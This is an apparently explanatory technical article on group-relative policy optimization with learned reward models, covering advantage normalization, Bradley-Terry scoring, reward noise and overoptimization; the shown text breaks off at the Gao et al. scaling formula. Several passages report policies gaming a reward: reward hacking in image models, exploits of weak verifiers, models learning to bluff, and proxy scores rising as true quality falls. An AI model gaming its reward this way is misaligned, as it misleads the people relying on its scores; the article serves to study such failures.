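# Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) with learned reward models

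## How GRPO works and what a learned reward model supplies

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each a number, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek, introduced the method. Its best-known uses rely on a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a known solution, a test or a rule. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the examples of running unit tests on code and checking a multiple-choice answer.

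Most requests to a language model can't be checked that way. No program can settle whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, or whether refusing to discuss a medicine was prudent or merely unhelpful. Developers who want to train on such requests usually use a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human (or AI) preferences between answers and then gives new answers a numerical score. GRPO's arithmetic stays the same when the scores come from a reward model. *Writing-Zero* (2025), for instance, applies the method to writing, where no answer key exists. But the scores are now imperfect estimates of what people would prefer.

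### One training step

The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$. At the start of a training step, a frozen copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to one prompt $q$. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the usual group size at about 8, but the DeepSeek team sampled 64.

The scorer then gives each answer a score $r_i$, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. An advantage tells the optimizer how strongly to raise an answer's probability (if positive) or lower it (if negative):

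$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

Suppose four answers to a request for travel advice score 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.29, so the advantages are +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so one answer's advantage can rise only if another's falls. If all the scores are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and the formula is undefined, a case that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats explicitly. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the divisor, as in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026).

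GRPO assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, because the reward model gives the whole answer a single score. If a reply has nine good sentences and one bad one, training raises or lowers the probability of all ten together.

The optimizer then adjusts the weights to maximize the following objective, averaged over prompts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

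Here $T_i$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives token $t$, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gave it. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is that ratio limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The clip limits how much one batch of samples can move the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen to 1.2 times its old value in an answer with a positive advantage, or fallen to 0.8 times in an answer with a negative advantage. The clip has an effect only if the trainer reuses a batch for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy once per round of sampling, when every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip had no effect.

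The last term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it token by token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The estimate is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. (Murphy notes that the estimate is unbiased but its gradient is not.) For the single-update case, *DeepSeekMath* derives the total weight that each token's gradient receives:

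$$\hat{A}_i + \beta\,(u - 1).$$

The DeepSeek team set $\beta = 0.04$. Since $u$ cannot fall below zero, the penalty can pull a token that the policy has come to favour down by at most 0.04, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. There is no limit in the other direction. If the policy has cut a token to a hundredth of its reference probability and the token still turns up in a sample, the penalty adds almost 4. So the penalty mainly holds up wording that the policy is abandoning, and does much less to restrain any particular habit that the policy is picking up.

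The factor $1/T_i$ is contentious for a different reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that it makes the penalty per token smaller for longer bad answers, which teaches the policy to write longer answers when it is wrong.

Three relatives of GRPO differ from it mainly in what they compare a score with:

- The centred advantage, $r_i - \mu$, keeps the subtraction and omits the division; it is the form in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed together with removing the length factor.
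- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean of the other $G-1$ scores, which gives the centred advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 for a group of eight.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, trains a value network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect at each point in an answer, and measures the actual reward against that prediction.

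The equivalence with RLOO follows from writing the group total as $r_i$ plus $G-1$ times the mean of the other rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the learning rate can absorb the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, so only the division by $\sigma$ changes the training objective. PPO subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO applies it outside the reward, so the penalty doesn't affect the group's mean or standard deviation.

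### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model usually learns from pairs. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the network has to assign scores that would explain their picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, state in this form:

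$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices that annotators made. If the network already scores the chosen answer far above the other, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. If it scores the rejected answer far higher, the loss is large and training shifts the two scores towards the right order. The pairs come from various sources. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions HelpSteer3, which has human annotations, and Skywork Reward V2, which learned from a large filtered collection of preferences.

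The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would not change any predicted preference, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself, and it can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 1.4 for an answer to a different prompt. This is one reason to expect GRPO to work well with reward models, since subtracting the group mean removes this arbitrary offset. *DeepSeekMath* makes the same argument for the method.

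If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, a gap of 3 predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 95% of the time, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 0.3 about 57%, and a gap of 0.03 about 50.7%. An experimenter would need roughly 17,000 human comparisons of the same two answers to shrink the margin of error to the size of that last effect. Reward models produce gaps this small whenever two answers are about equally good, and the number alone doesn't show that the gap is negligible.

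Zhu and colleagues doubt that even the larger gaps should be taken so literally. They argue that training on pairs mostly teaches a network which answer is better and leaves the size of the difference poorly determined. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against reward models ranging from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that GRPO's win rates varied considerably with the reward model. This is weak evidence of how fragile GRPO is in general, because they were proposing a rival method that did better in the comparison, but their explanation is plausible. The Bradley-Terry model also gives each answer a single number, so if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, however much data is used.

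### The reward model in DeepSeekMath

The DeepSeek team used a learned reward model to score answers in the paper that introduced GRPO, although the method is better known for its use with verifiers. They built the reward model from their 7-billion-parameter base model and used it to train a policy of the same size on about 144,000 questions. Accuracy without tools rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems).

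*DeepSeekMath* trained this reward model on automatically generated labels rather than preferences, following a recipe from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). A language model finishes a partial solution several times (eight in the *Math-Shepherd* experiments). The latest step in the partial solution gets a good label if any attempt reaches the known answer or, in a softer version, a label equal to the fraction of attempts that do. The reward model learns to predict these labels with an ordinary classification loss on single solutions, not pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy, since a solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

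The first GRPO run used a learned scorer whose labels traced back to an automatic check on the final answer. The run shows that GRPO can make progress on a neural network's estimates, but it is much weaker evidence about helpfulness or tone, which have no answer key. The argument that reward models are comparative by nature also does not really describe the reward model in the paper's own experiments. The DeepSeek team wrote that existing methods fully trust the reward signal, and noted that even PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps labelled by trained annotators, contains roughly 20% incorrect labels. They proposed future work on algorithms that tolerate noisy rewards and on reward models that express their own uncertainty.

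### Verifiers and reward models compared

| | Verifier | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Usually 0 or 1 | Any real number |
| Ties within a group | Common | Almost none |
| Noise | Low, though rules and tests can misfire | Present in every score |
| Systematic bias | Loopholes in the rule | Any feature that the preference data happened to favour |
| Answers unlike the training data | The same rule applies | Accuracy can fall without warning |

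A group produces no update when all $G$ verdicts agree, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ if the policy solves the problem with probability $p$. Bay and Yearick calculated this for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. A reward model practically never gives two different texts the same score, so GRPO pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answers and away from the lower-scoring ones even when all eight are nearly interchangeable.

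With eight binary verdicts, the divisor $\sigma$ is either zero or at least 0.33, the value for one correct answer among eight. With a reward model, similar answers can get nearly equal scores, so $\sigma$ can be very small, and dividing by it enlarges any differences between the scores.

Verifiers make mistakes too. For GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* uses text patterns to extract the chosen letter from the response, and these can misread an unusual phrasing. But a reward model, unlike a rule, can become less accurate when the policy's style changes, because it was trained only on the kinds of answers in its preference data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* therefore recommends a KL penalty with learned reward models, to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. With rule-based verifiers the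 paper drops the penalty, which also saves memory. *DeepSeekMath* tried another remedy, retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers mixed with 10% older data. Accuracy improved significantly over two rounds, with the larger gain in the first.

### Random and systematic error

It helps to write a reward model's score as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + b(x,y) + e(x,y).$$

The first term, $q$, is the quality that people would recognize in answer $y$. The offset $c$ is the same for every answer to prompt $x$, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. The systematic error $b$ remains, and it depends on recognizable features of the answer, such as its length, its formatting or a confident tone. The random error $e$ also remains, but it follows no pattern that the policy could learn.

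*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) illustrates both kinds of error by deliberately corrupting a verifier. Its experiments train a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in groups of eight. One version introduces random error by flipping the verifier's verdict at a chosen rate. Another introduces extreme systematic error by giving full marks to any response with the required markup around its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. In the random version, a hash of the response, the correct answer and two settings of the run decides each flip, so within a run the same response to the same question always gets the same verdict. The error is random only in the sense that it has no pattern across different answers. A reward model also normally gives a text the same score, and so the same error, every time.

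Larger groups and more prompts reduce the harm from random error in the reward model's scores, but not from systematic error. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a certain habit, such as giving a concrete example, is truly worth 0.1. Comparing one answer that has the habit with one that lacks it reveals almost nothing, but averaging over 400 of each shrinks the random part of the difference to about 0.035, which is small enough for the benefit to show. If the habit is instead worth nothing and the reward model overrates it by 0.1, the same 800 answers will show an equally clear advantage, and the policy will learn the habit just as readily. Systematic error of this kind is the main cause of overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Averaging the scores of several reward models removes only the errors they don't share, and models trained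 on the same preference data probably share quite a few.

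## Dividing by the group's standard deviation when scores are noisy

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four answers to another prompt 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04. The gaps in the first group are a hundred times as large, but GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, 1.118 in the first and 0.01118 in the second, cancels the difference in scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would nearly always prefer the best answer in the first group to the worst, while in the second group their choice would be close to a coin toss. Training still favors the best answer over the worst equally strongly in both groups.

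Groups of two are the extreme case. The standard deviation is then half the gap between the two scores, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference affects the advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training text-to-image models, calls the general problem "illusory advantage". When an image reward model gives nearly identical scores to all the images in a group, normalization magnifies the small differences, and the policy optimizes for them. The paper traces reward hacking in image models to this effect. GRPO uses the same formula for language models.

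### Direction within a group, weight between groups

Division does less to a single group than the example suggests. Write $s_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, which is the change in the weights that makes that answer more likely. Leaving aside the clip, the KL penalty and the length factor, one group contributes this much to the update:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}\,s_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\mu)\,s_i\right].$$

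The spread $\sigma$ is the same for every answer in the group, so it factors out of the sum. The term in brackets is what the centred advantage would contribute without the division. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore multiplies the length of the group's update by $1/\sigma$ without changing its direction. It also scales the signal and noise within the group equally, so their ratio stays the same.

The trouble arises because the optimizer sums the updates from all the prompts in a batch, so changing the prompts' weights changes the direction of the total. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when reinforcement learning teaches models to bluff, describes the division as keeping the sign of every advantage and weighting each group by the inverse of its spread. In the example above, GRPO multiplies the wide group's update by 0.89 and the tight group's update by 89.

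With the formula used here, the squared advantages in every group sum to $G$, however large or small the gaps between scores. If the advantages are only centred, the sum is $G\sigma^2$, so a group whose scores barely differ has almost no influence. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that make recommendations, gives the first sum as $G-1$ because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ under the root.

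A verifier limits this reweighting. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that division can therefore change the weight of one such group relative to another by a factor of at most 1.51. Even so, Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math the division raises the share of gradient going to very hard and very easy problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. But with a learned reward model, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, and a factor of 100 is quite possible.

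Coarse grading scales fall between binary verifiers and continuous reward scores. If an AI grader marks eight answers from 1 to 10 and gives seven of them a 7 and the other an 8, the advantages are −0.38 for each 7 and +2.65 for the 8. A verifier would produce the same advantages for one right answer and seven wrong ones.

A verifier also stops contributing to training once the policy has mastered a prompt, because every answer gets the same score. *PAPO* (2026), a paper on combining answer checks with rubric scores, found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training in a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper treats this as a defect because it slows learning. A reward model's scores also draw together as the answers to a prompt become alike, but they almost never tie, so dividing by the standard deviation scales the advantages back to full size at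 every step. The policy therefore keeps changing on prompts where there may be nothing left to learn.

Random gaps between scores mostly cancel across prompts, but systematic errors add up. Suppose there are ten prompts with two answers each, one longer than the other. In nine of them the answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.02 higher because of a slight bias towards length. In the tenth, the longer answer rambles and scores one point lower. If the advantages are only centred, the nine prompts contribute 0.01 each in favour of length and the tenth contributes 0.5 against it, so the policy learns to be brief. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt equal weight, so length is favoured nine to one.

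### A model of noisy scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give the most direct analysis of the random part of the problem, in a paper mainly about a diversity reward. They write each score as the answer's true utility plus noise:

$$r_i = f_i + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_i) = \tau^2.$$

If the noise is unrelated to the utility, the variances add, and the squared spread of a group is approximately

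$$\sigma^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2.$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1. Noise makes up approximately $\tau^2/(\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$ of that variance, a fraction that is small when the answers really differ and close to 1 when they don't. The fraction is approximate because a group of eight gives only a rough estimate of $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ and $\tau^2$.

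Suppose two prompts have the same noise variance, 0.1. The answers to prompt A differ a good deal in quality, with a true variance of 1, while the answers to prompt B are nearly interchangeable, with a true variance of 0.01.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 1 | 0.01 | |
| Noise variance | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Advantage variance with division | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Part of it due to noise | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 (50%) |
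| Advantage variance without division | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| Part of it due to noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 (17%) |

Prompt B's advantages are about 91% noise with or without division. Division raises the noise share of the total from 17% to half because it gives prompt B the same weight as prompt A. Li and colleagues conclude that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Only the second claim follows from their model, which shows that without noise division would be harmless in this respect, not that it would help.

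The example's result depends on the noise being equally large on every prompt. Suppose the noise variance on prompt B were 2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because its answers are unlike anything in the preference data. Without division, prompt B would have the larger spread and so the larger weight, and noise would make up about 68% of the total variance, compared with about 54% with division. Centring without division weights each group in proportion to its spread, which makes sense only where a large spread comes from real differences in quality.

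Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, reach a related result from another direction. They study language models that act over several turns, for example in puzzles or on shopping websites, and they ask how far the update computed from one group strays from its expected value. If $V$ is the variance of the observed reward across the policy's answers to a prompt, and $\tau^2$ is again the noise variance, they prove that with division

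$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2.$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the update. This error has a lower bound that rises as the reward variance falls. Without division, the factor $1/V$ disappears, so the bound is the same for prompts with small and large reward variance.

The ratio $\tau^2/V$ is the noise fraction from the table, 0.09 for prompt A and 0.91 for prompt B, so the floor is ten times as high for prompt B. The observed variance $V$ includes the noise, so it can't be smaller than $\tau^2$ and the ratio can't exceed 1. The amplification therefore has a ceiling, even though it grows as $1/V$. The bound covers only the error, and division enlarges the signal from the same prompt by the same factor, so the bound bears on the relative weight of prompts within a batch.

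The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero for each answer, as it would if the environment were random. A reward model breaks this assumption because it gives a text the same score, and so the same error, every time. The result should still roughly hold for errors that follow no pattern across answers, since a policy almost never writes the same long answer twice and such errors behave much like fresh noise, but it doesn't cover systematic errors.

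Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model learns less from prompts with little reward variance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in four runs. At every step, they ranked the prompts by reward variance and used a different quarter of the ranking in each run. The success rates were 21.1% for the quarter with the highest variance, 19.5% for the second, 10.7% for the third and 11.0% for the lowest. This fits the idea that equal weights waste updates on uninformative prompts. However, Sokoban's rewards come from the rules of the game, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much of the small variance on a helpfulness prompt is reward-model error.

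### What happens when the division goes

Li and colleagues ran the comparison most relevant to reward models. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model, scored them. One run used standard advantages and the other centred ones.

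They then evaluated the models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to a stored answer from GPT-4-turbo. Removing the division raised the win rate from 57.01% to 61.18%, or from 48.74% to 52.57% after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long answers. It also raised the win rate on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench from 2.08 to 2.28. The model averaged 5.28 distinct answers before any reinforcement learning, so noisy normalization can explain only a little of the lost variety.

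The differences are not large compared with the uncertainty. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, the intervals on the ArenaHard figures overlap slightly, and each setting seems to have been trained only once. The paper also reports two more pairs of runs, with a diversity term added to the reward, that provide further evidence. Removing the division raised the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 points in one pair and 3.5 in the other. The only opposite result was a 0.9-point loss on ArenaHard in the second of these pairs, well within the error.

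Removing the division changes the overall size of the advantages as well as the weights of the prompts, so it also changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. The paper lists a single learning rate and a single penalty coefficient for this setting, so some of the gain could come from a better balance between reward and penalty. Separating this effect from that of reweighting the prompts would require a sweep over the coefficient for each version.

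The division made almost no difference on mathematics. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a verifier's binary rewards. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 23.40% with division and 23.50% without, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.42% with division and 53.37% without. They attribute this to the absence of noise in these rewards. That may well be right, but the limit of 1.51 on the reweighting would predict a small effect even if the verifier made mistakes, so the mathematics result is weaker support for the noise explanation than it first appears.

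*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also found small effects, using rewards that depend on the other answers in the group. It trained 9-billion-parameter models to match the spread of opinions in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions. Results with and without division were indistinguishable in groups of two, and division was slightly worse in groups of four (an error of 0.207 against 0.181). In a simpler setting, the paper calculated that division shifts the mix of answers on which training settles by up to 0.19, and that the size of this shift rises and falls irregularly with group size. The trained models' mixes were within 0.01 of the calculated ones.

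### When the outcome itself is random

Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the direction of the update from a single sampled group. It can change the direction of the average update, however, if the same prompt receives different rewards on different occasions and the spread differs between those occasions. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a case of this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*.

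The models were trained to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is $\ln \hat{p}$ if the event occurs and $\ln(1-\hat{p})$ if it doesn't. On average, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true probability, so a model that maximizes it should be well calibrated.

Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.7 and the group's predictions all lie close to 0.7. A prediction 0.01 above the group's mean gains about 0.01/0.7, or 0.014, when the event occurs and loses about 0.01/0.3, or 0.033, when it doesn't. The event occurs 70% of the time, so the average effect is $0.7 \times 0.014 - 0.3 \times 0.033$, which is zero up to rounding. The policy shouldn't change here, and on average it isn't pushed to.

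GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 7/3 times as large when the event does not occur. The loss is larger than the gain by the same factor, so after division both have the same size, $a$. The average effect is $0.7a - 0.3a = 0.4a$, so the policy raises its prediction. The same imbalance remains at the higher value, because the more frequent outcome always determines the direction of the update.

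The experiments support this. In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, the model trained with standard GRPO predicted the lowest available probability wherever the true probability was below one half, and the highest wherever it was above. The expected calibration error, which is the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with division by the standard deviation and 0.002 without it. In a second test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on real laboratory data, with groups of four, to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a particular trait of the cells. The error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without, close to the 0.040 of RLOO and the 0.038 of PPO. The model's yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

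Both tests use outcomes that a program can check. The mechanism requires the reward to change for the whole group at once between visits to the same prompt, which doesn't happen with a fixed reward model. So the result is not evidence that GRPO with an ordinary reward model makes an assistant overconfident.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which behavior the policy learns when the judge varies. For example, each time the trainer visits a prompt, it might randomly draw one rater, or one reward model from a collection that score answers differently, to score the whole group. Suppose seven raters in ten score a detailed answer 0.1 higher than a less detailed one, and three in ten score it 1 lower. Adding detail then changes the average score by $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 1 = -0.23$. But if the answers differ only in detail, the division makes every rater's preference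 the same size, and the policy learns to add detail. Some people would defend that as majority rule, but it is a different objective from maximizing the average score, and a developer could adopt it without noticing.

### A limit on any one advantage

Because the squared advantages in a group sum to $G$, no single answer can have an arbitrarily large one. Let the largest advantage be $A$. The other $G-1$ advantages must sum to $-A$, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal, in which case those squares sum to $A^2/(G-1)$. So

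$$A^2 + \frac{A^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64. With the sample standard deviation, it becomes $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is 2.47 for a group of eight. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives the limit in this second form.

Dividing by the standard deviation protects against a reward model that mistakenly gives one answer an extreme score. Suppose the reward model scores a strange answer 30 when the other seven answers score about 1. The strange answer's centred advantage is about 25, which could outweigh the rest of the batch. With division it is at most 2.65. Limiting the total size of each update in the optimizer would also offer some protection, but only by shrinking every other prompt's contribution along with this one's.

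This protection also shrinks the differences among the other answers in the group. The outlier raises the standard deviation to about 9.6, so a one-point gap between two of the other answers becomes an advantage gap of about 0.1. The seven ordinary answers all receive nearly the same negative advantage, whether they are good or bad.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* works out the reverse case, in which one answer gets a huge penalty. As the penalty grows, that answer's advantage approaches its lower limit, and every other answer in the group approaches the same small positive advantage. This affects a method for catching answers that exploit a weak verifier. The trainer checks a random fraction of answers with a stronger verifier that takes more resources to run, and scales up each correction to make up for the unchecked answers. The corrections are right on average without division, but division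 limits the scaled-up penalty and gives the unchecked exploits in the same group a positive push. In one group with four exploits and four honest failures, the expected net push on the exploits was +0.468 with no checking, −0.468 with full checking and only +0.016 with sampled checks. A harmlessness reward that assigns −100 to a dangerous answer would run into the same limit, so raising the penalty beyond a certain point would have little further effect.

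### The case for keeping the division

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the original, practical argument for normalization. It says that division makes advantages comparable in size across prompts, so that prompts with highly variable rewards don't dominate, which lowers the variance of the gradient and makes training more stable. The paper, which is about noisy rewards, thus accepts the division as helpful, but it also acknowledges that consistent prompts with low variance contribute larger advantages.

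Division also removes the reward model's scale. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the standard advantages unchanged but makes the centred ones ten times as large. Two reward models can rank answers identically but differ this much in range. With centred advantages, a developer who swaps one for the other would have to retune the learning rate and the KL coefficient. The KL coefficient is harder to set because the spread of scores also varies between groups. With *DeepSeekMath*'s setting, the KL penalty's downward pull is at most 0.04. That hardly matters in the group that scored 1 to 4, where the best answer's centred advantage is 1.5, but it can exceed the best answer's centred advantage of 0.015 in the group that scored 2.01 to 2.04.

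Staying near the reference model seems a sensible default when the reward model can't tell the answers apart, but Wang and colleagues are wary of it. They sorted prompts into six buckets by reward variance and found that the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat, so these terms dominated on low-variance prompts. They argue that this pushes models towards stock phrases that ignore the details of the prompt, so they drop the low-variance prompts from the update.

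Their comparison of methods also contains the clearest case in which a version without division did worse. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. The two scored the same on Sokoban (12.1%) and on a set of mathematics questions (91.2%), and nearly the same on an arithmetic game. The division may not be the cause of the FrozenLake gap, because Dr. GRPO also changes the length factor, and a gap on one task out of four could also reflect an unlucky run. Still, one might have expected the centred form to do well on FrozenLake because its outcomes are random.

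Much of the disagreement is about what the spread of a group's scores means. If the reward model's gaps match people's real preferences, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a small spread means that people would hardly care which answer they got, and the group should get a small weight. If the gaps are arbitrary, with some kinds of prompt receiving compressed scores, a small spread doesn't indicate how much the prompt matters, and equal weights are reasonable. Zhu and colleagues' doubt about the size of reward gaps supports the second view. Taken far enough, it leads to replacing scores with ranks, which discards the gaps before any division. Li and colleagues' ablation supports the first view, at least for one reward model.

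### Softer ways to divide

Most implementations add a small constant $\kappa$ to the divisor, which allows a compromise between full division and none. Adding $\kappa$ multiplies every advantage in a group by $\sigma/(\sigma+\kappa)$. This factor is close to 1 when the spread $\sigma$ is much larger than $\kappa$, one half when they are equal, and close to zero when the spread is much smaller. A tiny $\kappa$ such as 0.0001 has little effect, and the top answer in the tight group still gets an advantage of 1.33 instead of 1.34. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the tight group's top advantage falls to 0.13, while the wide group's falls only to 1.23.

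Another option is to divide every group by one number computed from the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* recommends comparing the two methods by how they handle noise. Its rewards are estimates from a limited number of human responders, so small gaps within a group often reflect who happened to respond. Group scaling turns such gaps into advantages of ordinary size whose sign depends on chance, while batch scaling shrinks the advantages in proportion to the group's spread relative to the batch's. Batch scaling also removes the dependence on the reward model's overall scale, which is one of the main reasons for dividing at all, and it preserves differences in spread between prompts.

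| Rule | Top answer, scores 1 to 4 | Top answer, scores 2.01 to 2.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's spread | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Divide by the group's spread plus 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| Divide both groups by their pooled spread, 0.79 | 1.90 | 0.019 |
| No division | 1.50 | 0.015 |

The constant has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Its effect depends on the reward model's scale, so a value of 0.1 that works for one reward model may have little effect for another whose scores range ten times as widely. More importantly, the constant mainly shrinks the advantages of groups with a small spread, and noise widens the spread. In the example with prompts A and B, the noise variance of 0.1 keeps prompt B's spread at about 0.33 even though its answers are nearly equal in quality. A constant of 0.1 therefore lowers the noise in the combined advantages only from 50% to about 43%. To do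 much better, a trainer would need an estimate of how noisy the reward model is on each prompt, which can't be computed from the scores in a single group.

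## How the reward model's score and real quality come apart during training

A trainer using a learned reward model has just one measure of progress at every step, the model's score. Lambert, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, says this score usually keeps rising while separate evaluations peak and then decline. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To find the peak, the trainer needs to measure quality independently at many points in the run, but human ratings cost too much to collect that often.

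### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called this model the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy with PPO (GRPO did not exist yet) and tracked the gold score of its answers, which did not affect training. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without any training of the policy.

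In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten sampled answers, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of a hundred, it gave its highest score to a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). The gold score on a single question is erratic (with 30,000 samples it was back at 0.55), but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

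Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy at the start of training. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence and the gold score set to zero at the start, the reinforcement learning runs fit

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

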